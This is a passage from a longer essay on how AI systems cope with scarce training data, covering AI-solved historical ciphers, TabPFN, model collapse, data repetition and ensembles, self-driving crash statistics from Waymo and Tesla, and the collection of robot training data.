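In autumn 2026, people used general models to solve historical ciphers, a task that offers almost no examples to train on. A code written for one general's letters may survive in a single message, with no solved message in the same code to learn from. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. It took six hours, and Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

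Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of a user who asked the model to try to break any of the unsolved messages on a website about Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War.

1. The model picked one message as the most promising, and suspected that a neighbouring message had a related text.
2. After several failed approaches, it guessed that the hidden text contained the place name "Rosenow" twice in a row.
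3. It wrote a simulator of the Enigma machine, and a program to search for settings that would turn this guess into the letters of the message.
4. The search found the key, which turned the whole message into readable text.

The model got its German, history and codebreaking methods from pre-training, and the rest of the work was computation. It needed no examples because a wrong key produces gibberish, which let it check its own answer. *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) lists clear proof or disproof of an answer as the most important condition for success on such problems, and also mentions fully digitised data. A cup detector has no similar check, because mistaking a vase for a cup doesn't produce gibberish.

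### Learning from artificial tables

Pre-training on real data works well for text because words mean roughly the same thing from one document to the next. In tables, a 7 may be a dose in one and a postal district in another, so training on data about one company's customers teaches a model little about another's machines. Most tables are also small. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) note in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a dataset-sharing site, have fewer than 10,000 rows.

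Their model, TabPFN, learns from tables that a program invents. To make one table, the program takes these steps:

1. It draws a random network of causes and effects.
2. It assigns a random formula to each link, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds some noise.
3. It feeds random numbers in at the top of the network and records the values that result. Each pass produces one row.
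4. It picks some points in the network as the columns and another as the answer to predict.

TabPFN received about 100 million such tables with some of the answers hidden, and learned to fill them in. A user gives it a real table with answers for some rows, and it fills in the rest in one pass without changing its parameters. In effect, it averages over the kinds of process that could have produced the table, giving more weight to those that fit the known answers better. Its prior assumptions about these processes come from the program that generated the training tables.

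On 57 real datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns, TabPFN beat the established methods on average. It took a few seconds, while the other methods were allowed up to four hours of tuning. With half of the rows, TabPFN did as well as the next best method did with all of them, which is a modest reduction in the data needed.

Later versions handle larger tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the company that develops the model, gives the largest sizes at which each version led the standard tests:

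| Version | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| First TabPFN | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 200 |

These are the developer's own figures. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review, lists TabPFN-2.5 as handling only 50,000 rows. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested models of this type on 142 datasets and found a limit at around 100,000 rows. Pre-trained table models were clearly ahead on half the datasets, and at least one matched the best other method on another fifth. On the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 rows, tuned versions of older methods won, and even TabPFN-3 fell far behind. Several of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which makes this unfavourable result more believable. Weak results on large tables matter little to a company with scarce data, though.

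More importantly, these models also did worse when the test cases came from groups missing from the training data, such as a new country or hospital. After allowing for table size, this was the only property that clearly predicted a poor result.

Results on hospital data are less encouraging. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve older methods on twelve tasks. TabPFN-2.5 beat the best older method on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUC, and typically took over five times as long to run. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the best older method for each task is whichever of the twelve happened to score highest. The cohorts were also fairly large, at 788 to 139,528 patients. Still, a hospital that already has a well-tuned system would probably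 gain little from switching to TabPFN-2.5.

### Altered copies of real examples

An easier way to get more examples is to alter the ones already collected. A photograph of a cup still shows a cup after it is cropped a little or darkened, so each altered copy keeps its label. The random cropping that Zhang and colleagues tried on Inception works this way. The copies contain no new cups, but they teach the network a prior assumption, that certain changes don't affect the label. The method fails when that assumption is wrong. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so training on it as a 6 would do harm.

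Text is harder to alter without changing its meaning. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden. The models had to predict the next token both times. A model can memorise a passage from a few distinctive details, such as a rare name, and then recall the next word without learning anything useful. Hiding tokens makes those details unreliable, so the model has to rely more on patterns that also occur in other text.

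The gain was small, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. It was largest for the largest models, which have the most capacity to memorise. The method also needs more computing power because each passage goes through the model twice.

### Training on generated text

Generated examples can add variety that altered copies lack. In *EnvLunch* (2026), models that had to analyse data by taking a series of actions were first trained on *synthetic trajectories*, which are artificial records of such actions. Models without this training needed 8 to 32 times as many human-annotated examples, with a median of 16, to match the accuracy that the pretrained models reached with the smallest annotated set. On two of the tests, the model without it never reached that accuracy. Robot developers hope for similar savings from simulators and from videos of people.

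Training on model output has its own risk, which researchers call *model collapse*. The earlier example of 50,000 kinds of situation with Zipf frequencies shows how it happens. A collection of 50,000 real cases contains about 12,700 of the kinds. If a model reproduces the frequencies in that collection perfectly and generates 50,000 new cases, the new collection contains only about 9,300 kinds, because many of those that appeared only once in the real collection are missed by chance. A kind that drops out can't come back, so the number keeps falling if a second model trains on this output, a third on the second's and so on. After five rounds, about 4,900 kinds are left.

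Shumailov and others (2024) ran such a loop with a small language model and text from Wikipedia. Each model trained on the output of the one before, and the models got steadily worse at predicting real text. When a tenth of the real text stayed in the training data at every round, the damage was minor. Gerstgrasser and others (2024) found that adding generated text to the real text, instead of replacing it, kept the error from growing without limit. Collapse is therefore a danger mainly for developers who discard their real data, or who collect new data from a web full of model output and can't tell that output from human writing.

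A single round of training one model to imitate another can even help. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a model to imitate another of the same size and design, and the copy predicted new text better than the original did. Neither model had new facts about the world, so the improvement came from making better use of the same text.

### Going over the same text again

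The simplest way to get more out of a fixed collection is to train on it more than once. Until about 2023, developers of large language models rarely did this, because fresh text was available. Muennighoff and others (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition is worth. In their formula, R further passes over a collection are worth as much as this many fresh collections of the same size:

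R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

The fitted constant R* was about 15.4. At that value, four passes in total over a collection of text help about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes help about as much as one pass over 10.6 times as much. The benefit of further passes levels off at the equivalent of about 16.4 times as much fresh text.

According to this formula, another pass always helps at least a little. In practice, loss on new text eventually rises because of *overfitting*, where the model starts to memorise accidental details of the collection. When fitting the formula, Muennighoff and others left out most of the runs where this occurred.

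Kim and colleagues asked how good a model a developer could train with a fixed collection of data and unlimited computing power. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, too many passes over the text made the models worse, and so did too many parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The first remedy was much stronger *weight decay*, a form of regularisation that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the examples keep pushing it in the same direction, which general patterns do and accidental details mostly don't. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. Larger models then did better again, and their loss followed this curve, where N is the number of parameters in billions:

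loss ≈ 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43. As a second remedy, Kim and colleagues trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Such a group of models is called an *ensemble*. Three models of 300 million parameters each together had a lower loss than the infinitely large single model would. With better settings, the estimated limit as more models of this size were added was 3.27.

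Kim and colleagues estimated that a developer who combined larger models with larger ensembles could match the ordinary method with 5.17 times less text. That figure compares estimated limits, which nobody can reach. They got a more practical result from further training on text about mathematics, where an ensemble with 4 billion tokens did better than the ordinary method with 73 billion.

### Why more models overfit less than a bigger one

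An ensemble of ten models has as many parameters as one model ten times the size, so it may seem odd that only the big one overfits. The difference is in what each can memorise. Scaling laws for repeated text include a penalty for overfitting, which Lovelace and others (2026) write as

P × (R − 1)^δ × (N / U^γ)^κ

In this formula, R is the total number of passes, U is the number of different tokens in the collection, N is the size of the model, and the other letters are fitted constants. The penalty grows with N because a larger model can store more accidental details. Adding a separate model to an ensemble leaves N unchanged, so no member memorises more than before.

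The members also memorise different things. Each starts from its own random parameters and takes the text in a different order, so part of its error is random. If that part has variance σ² in each of M independent models, it has variance σ²/M in their average. Averaging two models removes half of this variance, averaging four removes three-quarters, and averaging eight removes seven-eighths. The general patterns in the text are the same for all the models, so averaging preserves them.

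This also explains why, in the results of Kim and colleagues, the best members for a large ensemble were trained for more passes and with less weight decay than the best single model. Each member was a little overfitted, but averaging removes much of the harm, and each has had more chance to learn something the others missed.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a recipe for dividing a computing budget between larger models, more passes over the data and more models. On 100 million tokens of web text, the best earlier recipe reached a loss of 3.35 nats (units based on natural logarithms), then got worse as the budget grew. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same budget and went below 3.20 with ten times as much. A loss of 3.35 is equivalent to choosing among 28.5 equally likely tokens, and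 3.20 to choosing among 24.5.

About half of the improvement required no extra computing power. A large part of the recipe is adjusting weight decay, which earlier recipes kept fixed. Under the fitted formula, weight decay should increase by 58% when the number of passes doubles and decrease by 45% when the amount of text doubles. This adjustment alone only delayed the point at which more computing made the model worse, and ensembles were needed to keep the loss falling.

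These methods take a great deal of computing. Baron and colleagues estimate that a second model becomes worthwhile once the computing budget reaches about 14,000 × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of tokens in the training collection. For 100 million tokens, that is 2.2 × 10^19, or about 7,000 times what the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would use on the same text. For 10 trillion tokens it would be 7 × 10^28, but this is an extrapolation to a collection 25,000 times the size of the largest they tested. Ensembling suits a company with a small archive and plenty of money for computing better than a developer training on most of the web. An ensemble also takes more computing to run than a single model, but a single model can be trained to imitate it. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, one model that imitated an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

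### The supply of public text

Interest in these methods grew because developers expected to run out of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for pre-training grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3%. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, computing power grows with the square of the amount of training text, so a fourfold yearly increase requires doubling the text each year.

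The best-known forecast, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos and others, 2024), estimated that training sets would match the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with a middle estimate of 2028. It put the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Baron and colleagues cite the forecast as predicting 2026, the earliest year in its range.

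The early date was probably too pessimistic. Qwen 3, released in 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the estimated stock. If training sets doubled every year from there, they would reach about 300 trillion tokens in 2028, the middle of the range. This is a rough check, since several leading companies keep the size of their training sets secret and some may be further along. The shortage would also be gradual, because good text on a particular subject can run out long before text in general does, and the methods above stretch what is left.

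This forecast is irrelevant to most companies. Another 100 trillion tokens of public text wouldn't much help a start-up that needs pictures of rare faults in turbine blades.

### What the data doesn't contain

Models can struggle with even a simple idea if their training data leaves it out. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tested whether language models could work out the number zero without seeing it in training, and they had difficulty. A small pre-trained model got over 60% of the test questions right with 64 examples of zero mixed in, and over 90% with 1,024. A model without pre-training also improved, but consistently needed more examples.

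A good enough reasoner could work out zero from the rules of arithmetic, but reasoning alone can't supply many of the facts that products depend on, such as how often a new type of bearing fails in the cold or which complaints a particular bank counts as urgent. Averaging a hundred cup detectors trained in the same kitchen gives a better detector for that kitchen, but it doesn't make up for the lack of training examples from beaches.

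Ciphers have this limit too. In the AFP report in The Straits Times, Tomokiyo said that some tough ones might stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help AI with them. For short messages, the limit is mathematical. If a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, there are 26! possible keys, and narrowing them down to one takes about 88 bits of information. Each letter of an English message supplies about 3.2 bits, because English is so predictable. By this calculation, which goes back to Claude Shannon in 1949, a message of fewer than about 28 letters usually has several readable solutions. A faster computer can find more of these solutions, but identifying the one the writer meant requires finding the key or another message in the same cipher.

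## Evidence from self-driving cars and robots

Self-driving cars and general-purpose robots both took longer to arrive than their developers expected, and people in both industries often blame a shortage of data. If data was the main barrier, the products should have improved as data accumulated, and the companies with the most data should be ahead. The record of self-driving cars mostly contradicts this, at least if data is measured in miles driven. The explanation fits robots better, although robot hardware is also far from ready.

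### Data to train a car and data to prove it safe

Developers of self-driving cars need driving data to train the system, and then more to show that it is safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles it would take to show that self-driving cars kill no more people than human drivers do.

1. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Call the chance of a death in any one mile F, so F is 1.09 × 10^−8.
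2. A car exactly that dangerous gets through n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)^n.
3. For 95% confidence, a car that dangerous must have at most a 5% chance of such a lucky run, so (1 − F)^n has to fall to 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F), which is about 3.0 / F, or 275 million miles.

This is the earlier bound for a finite list of rules when the list has only one rule. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

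The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume no deaths. By the same reasoning, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as safe as human drivers. Injuries are much easier to study. Police recorded 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

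Other estimates are larger because they are for stricter safety targets. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers, Volvo's of 5 billion for a 50% improvement, and the supplier Mobileye's of 30 billion for 99.9%. The paper objects that all three models assume a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is fair, but the figure of 275 million miles doesn't depend on a bell curve.

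Training takes far fewer miles. The largest published study of how driving models improve with data, which Waymo released in 2025, used 5.6 million miles, about a fiftieth of RAND's minimum. Each mile contributes much more to training than to a count of deaths, which records only about one event every 90 million miles. Waymo's researchers cut their recordings into 541 million training examples, about 97 per mile, and each example includes what the road users did next, which serves as the correct answer.

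RAND's calculation also assumes that nobody knows anything about the car before it sets off. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that a more realistic question is how much the driving adds to what the developer could already claim. For example, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it covers only the mistakes that people make. A new kind of mistake by the software would show up on the road, or in a simulation that somebody had thought to run.

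### Crash records from Waymo and Tesla

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The rates below, from Waymo's own figures, compare its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. They show the number of crashes per million miles with any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
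| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. These gaps are too big to be luck. The comparison rests on some judgement, because people don't report every crash to the police and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for that. But it doesn't adjust the rate for serious injuries, where the gap is widest. Waymo did the analysis itself, though it used crash reports that the law requires and methods that journals have reviewed.

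At its spring average of 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo must have passed RAND's 275 million in early July. That doesn't settle the question of deaths, because the minimum applies only to a record without any, and the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers motorcycles, trucks and motorways, whereas Waymo's comparison covers passenger vehicles on city streets. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate finding on deaths. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the five areas gets much snow. In unusual situations, the car can also ask a person at a remote centre for information.

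Tesla's record without a human supervisor is much shorter. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's figures in July. At the rate in Waymo's table, human drivers in Austin would average about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and would have none 29% of the time, so Tesla's claim is weak evidence even if "notable" covers every injury.

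The mileage has grown quickly since then. By early September, Tesla's Robotaxis had driven 1 million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Tesla's best week up to mid-October was 558,000 miles, a seventh of Waymo's average (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). On December 2, Tesla announced more than 10 million "autonomous" miles. According to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, it is unclear whether that total includes miles with a supervisor on board. Most of the fleet, more than 1,300 cars, operates in Texas and Florida.

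Ten million driverless miles would be enough to judge injury crashes but not deaths. Human drivers in Austin would have about 32 injury crashes over that distance. Early reports on the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seater without a steering wheel, are mixed. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. Four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 kilometres per hour. The two crashes that caused injuries happened at higher speeds, in tests with a driver on board.

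Waymo's expansion comes closest to testing how a self-driving system performs in a new city. Waymo has driven far fewer miles in Austin and Atlanta than in the other three areas, but its crash rates there are no worse. Those rates are based on only about 11 and 7 crashes, so each could be wrong by a factor of two, but even then they would be far below the human rates. This suggests that much of what the system learned in San Francisco or Phoenix carries over. However, the training data may have included driving in the new cities. Waymo maps the roads first, and its figures don't include how much local driving went into training or how the cars performed in their first weeks. Moving between two warm American cities is also a fairly mild distribution shift, and a snowy city would be a harder test.

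### Why more miles need not mean better driving

Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with its Full Self-Driving software, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. Waymo's cars have driven a small fraction of that, yet Waymo offered rides without a driver at least five years before Tesla did. According to Kothari, Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million test miles and one more year for the next 10 million. So it had only about 20 million when it began building its driverless record. Most of its 271 million miles came later, because the system already worked well enough for Waymo to send out more cars, so high mileage can be a result of good driving as well as a cause.

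*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a Waymo study (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), measured how driving models improve with scale. The models receive the positions and speeds of traffic over five seconds, with a map and the state of the traffic lights, and predict how up to eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. The team trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. The training data was 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, which the team had filtered to remove duplicates and keep interesting situations.

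The driving models' prediction error fell roughly as a power law as computing power grew. With ten times the computing power, the best approach was to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it used far more data per parameter. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs many examples to learn uncommon kinds of driving.

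The team also had the models drive in simulation for 30 seconds at a time. They counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much further or less far than the human driver had. Failures fell along a similar curve. This matters because a model that predicts well can still drive badly once its small mistakes lead it into situations that the training data doesn't cover. The count mixes crashes with harmless differences in pace, though. The team increased data, model size and computing power together, so the study shows that scale helps, but not how much another million miles of driving data would help on its own.

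The curves also began to flatten. Baniodeh and colleagues mention several possible reasons, such as the limited size of the dataset, overlap between examples, details missing from the simplified description of the scene, and the unpredictability of other people. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same pattern on a smaller scale. Models that imitated recorded driving levelled off after about 20,000 traffic scenes, while models that learned by trial and error in a simulator had almost stopped improving by 10,000.

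A company with more miles may not get a better self-driving system. Most miles repeat earlier ones, so a hundred more hours on the same motorway probably add little, just as extra recordings in familiar places did little for the robots of Lin and colleagues. A model that has to run on a computer in the car may also be too small to benefit from more examples, as the smallest speech networks at Baidu were. Waymo used trained drivers, but a system that imitates ordinary customers will also pick up their bad habits. Much of a car's safety also comes from things other than training examples, such as sensors and maps. Waymo's cars use laser sensors, radar, cameras and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras.

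One critic, Motorhead (2026), argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software have grown faster than miles driven. Motorhead counts 414 off-highway crashes with airbag deployments while the software was in use from January to September 2026, 186% more than a year earlier. Highway crashes rose by 160%. Part of the explanation may be that drivers now use the software more in cities, where driving is harder. The city share of miles rose from 36% to 42%. The figures don't show that the software got worse, or that the fleet improved steadily as it drove more miles.

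A shortage of miles probably did not hold self-driving cars back. A few million well-chosen miles are enough to train a capable driving model, and any well-funded company can record that many. Companies are short of evidence about deaths and of examples of rare events, which they can get only by driving a great deal or by simulation.

### Why robots have no ready-made data

A carmaker can record every trip its customers make, but a robot company has no such supply because hardly anyone uses robots for everyday tasks yet. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, contrasts this with language models, whose developers found trillions of words already online. A robot needs examples that pair what its cameras see with the movements its joints should make next. People post plenty of cooking videos, but these don't include joint angles or grip force. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure, which makes humanoid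 robots, says there is no "YouTube for robot behaviors".

*HumanScale* (2026) estimates that all public robot recordings add up to about 20,000 hours, or a little over two years of continuous movement. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, describes a "100,000-year data gap", the time a person would need to read all the text that language models train on. The comparison with reading is loose, because an hour of video contains much more information than an hour of text. *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldberg's point that eight hours of tedious work yield only eight hours of robot data.

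### Steering robots and wearing their grippers

The traditional way to record robot data is *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records its camera images and joint movements. The data fits the robot exactly because it comes from the same machine. But the operator usually can't feel what the robot is touching, so the movements are clumsy and delicate tasks go badly. Each recording also requires a robot, an operator and a prepared scene. According to *HumanScale*, even the low-cost ALOHA system costs about $20,000 per station.

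A good part of teleoperated data is unusable. *Ego Guidance* (2026) kept only 66% of DROID, a public collection of teleoperated tasks, after removing failures, recordings without movement, and recordings with missing instructions or labels. That left 230 hours. Other teams may filter more or less strictly.

These figures give a rough estimate of what large-scale teleoperation would cost. At a usable share of 66%, a million usable hours take about 1.5 million recorded hours. Assuming operators earn $20 an hour, wages come to $30 million. If each station runs for 2,000 hours a year, recording everything in one year takes about 760 stations, which cost another $15 million. Supervisors, repairs, rooms and props would add a lot, and a humanoid robot costs more than a pair of simple arms. Even so, the best-funded companies seem able to afford it. The harder problem is variety, because stations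 stay in one building and robots need training data from many places. China plans at least 60 robot training centres, according to Humanoid.guide's *Human video data emerges as key to training humanoid robots*, and they will all face this problem.

A wearable or hand-held gripper, like the one that Lin and colleagues used, lets people record data without a robot. They do a task with the same kind of pincer that the robot has, and a camera and sensors record how it moves. The device is cheap and easy to carry, but pincers can't do everything that fingers can, and a person may reach in ways that a robot arm can't follow. The start-up Generalist has collected over half a million hours of data with such devices, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. If that figure is right, the company has 25 times as much data as all public robot recordings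 combined.

### Filming people and converting the video

First-person video, recorded by a camera on someone's head, is even cheaper to collect. It shows real homes and workplaces, natural movements and a very wide range of objects. But it doesn't record force or touch, the hands often hide the object, and the body it shows is a human's rather than a robot's. The collections have grown quickly. The figures below come from *HumanScale*, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* and the report on Generalist.

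| Collection | What it contains | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| All public robot data | Robot recordings | About 20,000 |
| EgoScale (NVIDIA) | Human video with labelled movements | 20,854 |
| UniHand-2.0 | Recordings of people and of 30 kinds of robot | Over 35,000 |
| DreamDojo | Human video | About 44,000 |
| JoyAI-RA 0.5 (JD) | Human video, plus 8,000 hours of robot data | Over 53,000 |
| Generalist | Recordings from wearable pincers | Over 500,000 |
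| DYNA-2 (Dyna Robotics) | Human video | Over 1 million |
| HumanNet | Human video, mostly first-person | 1 million |

Figure's programme is one of the largest. *Introducing Index* describes the company's app, which pays people to film themselves doing chores and jobs. In its first four months, people in 108 countries downloaded the app 264,000 times and uploaded 16 million videos, and Figure paid them $15 million. The company has committed over $1 billion to data and computing for the following 12 months. It receives 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that rate, it takes about 11 hours to collect as much footage as the whole public supply of robot data.

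The Index recordings are varied, with 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places in every 1,000 hours, or one new place for about every nine hours of video. Before using the videos, Figure filters out poor recordings, checks for fraud, removes near-duplicates, balances the mix of tasks and adds written descriptions. The upload total therefore overstates the useful data, and Figure doesn't say what share it keeps. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI plans $3.5 billion humanoid supercomputer build* adds that volume alone doesn't show that the skills will transfer to a robot body, especially in unfamiliar places and on long tasks.

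A program can make human video look like robot data by replacing the person with a robot. *Ego2Robot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this on the largest scale so far.

1. Software locates the joints of each hand in every frame. The thumb becomes one jaw of a gripper, and a weighted average of the index and middle fingertips becomes the other.
2. It smooths the movement and slows it down by a factor of 1.7 to 4, because people work much faster than teleoperated robots.
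3. It erases the person's arms from the picture and fills in the background.
4. It searches for a place where the robot could stand and still reach every position.
5. It draws the robot into the scene, behind or in front of objects as appropriate.
6. It removes recordings with impossible movements, collisions or actions that no longer match the task.

Wang and colleagues repeated this for 15 kinds of robot, which turned about 1,940 hours of human video into 18,561 hours of robot data. Fifteen complete copies would have come to 29,100 hours, so about 64% of that remained. The robot data still contains at most 1,940 hours of different events. Like the cropped and darkened photographs in the previous section, the copies mainly teach the model to ignore details that don't matter, in this case the robot's appearance.

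To test whether the converted data helped, the team pre-trained one model only on robot data, drawn from a pool of about 6,565 hours, and others on mixtures of robot and converted data. Each model had the same number of pre-training steps. The team then fine-tuned every model on 50 demonstrations of each of 50 tasks and tested them in a simulator.

| Test | Success with robot data only | Success with half converted video |
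|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 62.2% | 68.1% |
| Several conditions changed at random | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Changed lighting, background or robot colour | 61.4% | 67.3% |
| Unfamiliar objects or rephrased instructions | 46.2% | 54.1% |
| A different type of robot | 23.8% | 27.2% |

The converted video produced modest gains. It helped least on tests that changed several things at once and on tests with a different type of robot, even though it showed 15 types. A mixture that was only a quarter converted video barely helped on most of these tests.

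### What simulation can and can't supply

In a simulator, a developer can run thousands of robots at once without breaking anything, and knows the exact position of every object. A program can also supply the correct labels for free. *Here's A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don't Need A Billion Dollars* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a start-up called Antioch. Its co-founder Harry Mellsop thinks Figure's approach is sound but too expensive for most companies. He proposes training mostly in simulation and using a small amount of real data to correct the simulator. Amazon's Ring, which makes home security devices, found that Antioch's simulations matched real results, even in situations that Antioch hadn't used to tune them.

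But security cameras are an easy case because they don't touch anything. Humanoid.guide notes that simulators struggle with soft objects and fine movements, which is probably why simulation has helped cars more than household robots. Cars are meant to avoid contact, so a simulator mostly has to get positions and speeds right. A robot that folds a shirt depends on how the cloth bends, slips and bunches up, and if the simulated physics is slightly wrong, the robot learns movements that fail on a real shirt. The unusable share of simulated data is hard to state in hours because a whole batch can be useless if the simulator gets the material wrong.

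### Success in unfamiliar conditions

Developers have to collect robot data for their customers' own homes and factories. The best measurements from 2026 show that robots improve as training data grows, but they don't come close to showing that a robot can enter any home and start working.

The tests of DYNA-2 cover the widest range of training data. Dyna Robotics pre-trained versions of the model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of human video. It then fine-tuned each version on 14 tasks for simple arms, arms with human-like hands and a prototype humanoid, using at most 10 hours of robot data per task. The average score rose with each increase in video, from 20% to 28%, 45% and 53%, according to gmagazine. In its announcement, Dyna Robotics (2026) calls this smooth, predictable improvement without a plateau.

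The score was still rising, but slowly for the amount of data. A power law fitted to gmagazine's figures for the model's error in predicting robot movements has an exponent of 0.0713, which makes it nearly as flat as the Baidu curve for predicting words. At that rate, halving the error takes about 17,000 times as much data. The average score rose by 11 points for each tenfold increase in data. If that continued, reaching 90% would take over 2 billion hours. Figure would need about 150 years to record that much at its current rate, or about a year and a half if it reaches its goal of recording a hundred times faster. This forecast rests on four data points and could easily be wrong in either direction, but it explains why companies are planning such large data collections.

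DYNA-2's tests also don't measure success in an unfamiliar home, because each version first practised the task on the robot. JD's model kept scoring higher on real robots as the company increased the human video from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours, but that is only a tenfold range.

Unfamiliar objects alone can cut a robot's success rate by more than half. In simulator tests by Wang and colleagues, the model with only robot data succeeded 62.2% of the time in familiar conditions, but 29.3% of the time with objects it hadn't trained on for that task. Pre-training on three parts converted video to one part robot data raised the lower figure to 40.0%. Lin and colleagues reached roughly 90% in real unfamiliar places, using a separate system for each simple task, and this is still the best such result that comes with a count of training data.

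### More data or better methods

People who believe that robots mostly need more data can point to results that improve with more data. Oana Jinga, a co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Dexory, told Fortune that the industry doesn't have enough data to train robots properly. NVIDIA found that more than 20,000 hours of first-person video raised success at tasks like folding clothes by over 50%, according to Humanoid.guide. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) describes the transfer of skills from people to robot hands as essentially a matter of scale. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reports that human video roughly doubled results on tasks with little robot data.

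Others expect better methods to reduce the need for robot data. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a model built from a video generator that predicts both what the camera will see next and how the robot should move. It generalised to new tasks and places more than twice as well as the leading conventional models, and it adapted to a new type of robot with 30 minutes of data. Presumably the video generator had already learned much about how objects move, so the model didn't have to learn that from robot data.

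The type of data can matter more than the amount. *HumanEgo* (2026) divided 30 minutes of recording time between teleoperation and first-person video.

| Share of human video | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| 25% | 72.5% |
| 75% | 90% |
| All | 95% |

The human recordings were smoother, had almost no idle time and covered more of the space. This result applies to a method designed to ignore the difference between a hand and a gripper, and it may not hold for long tasks or robots with very different bodies. But it shows that an hour of teleoperation and an hour of human video are not interchangeable, so totals in hours can be misleading.

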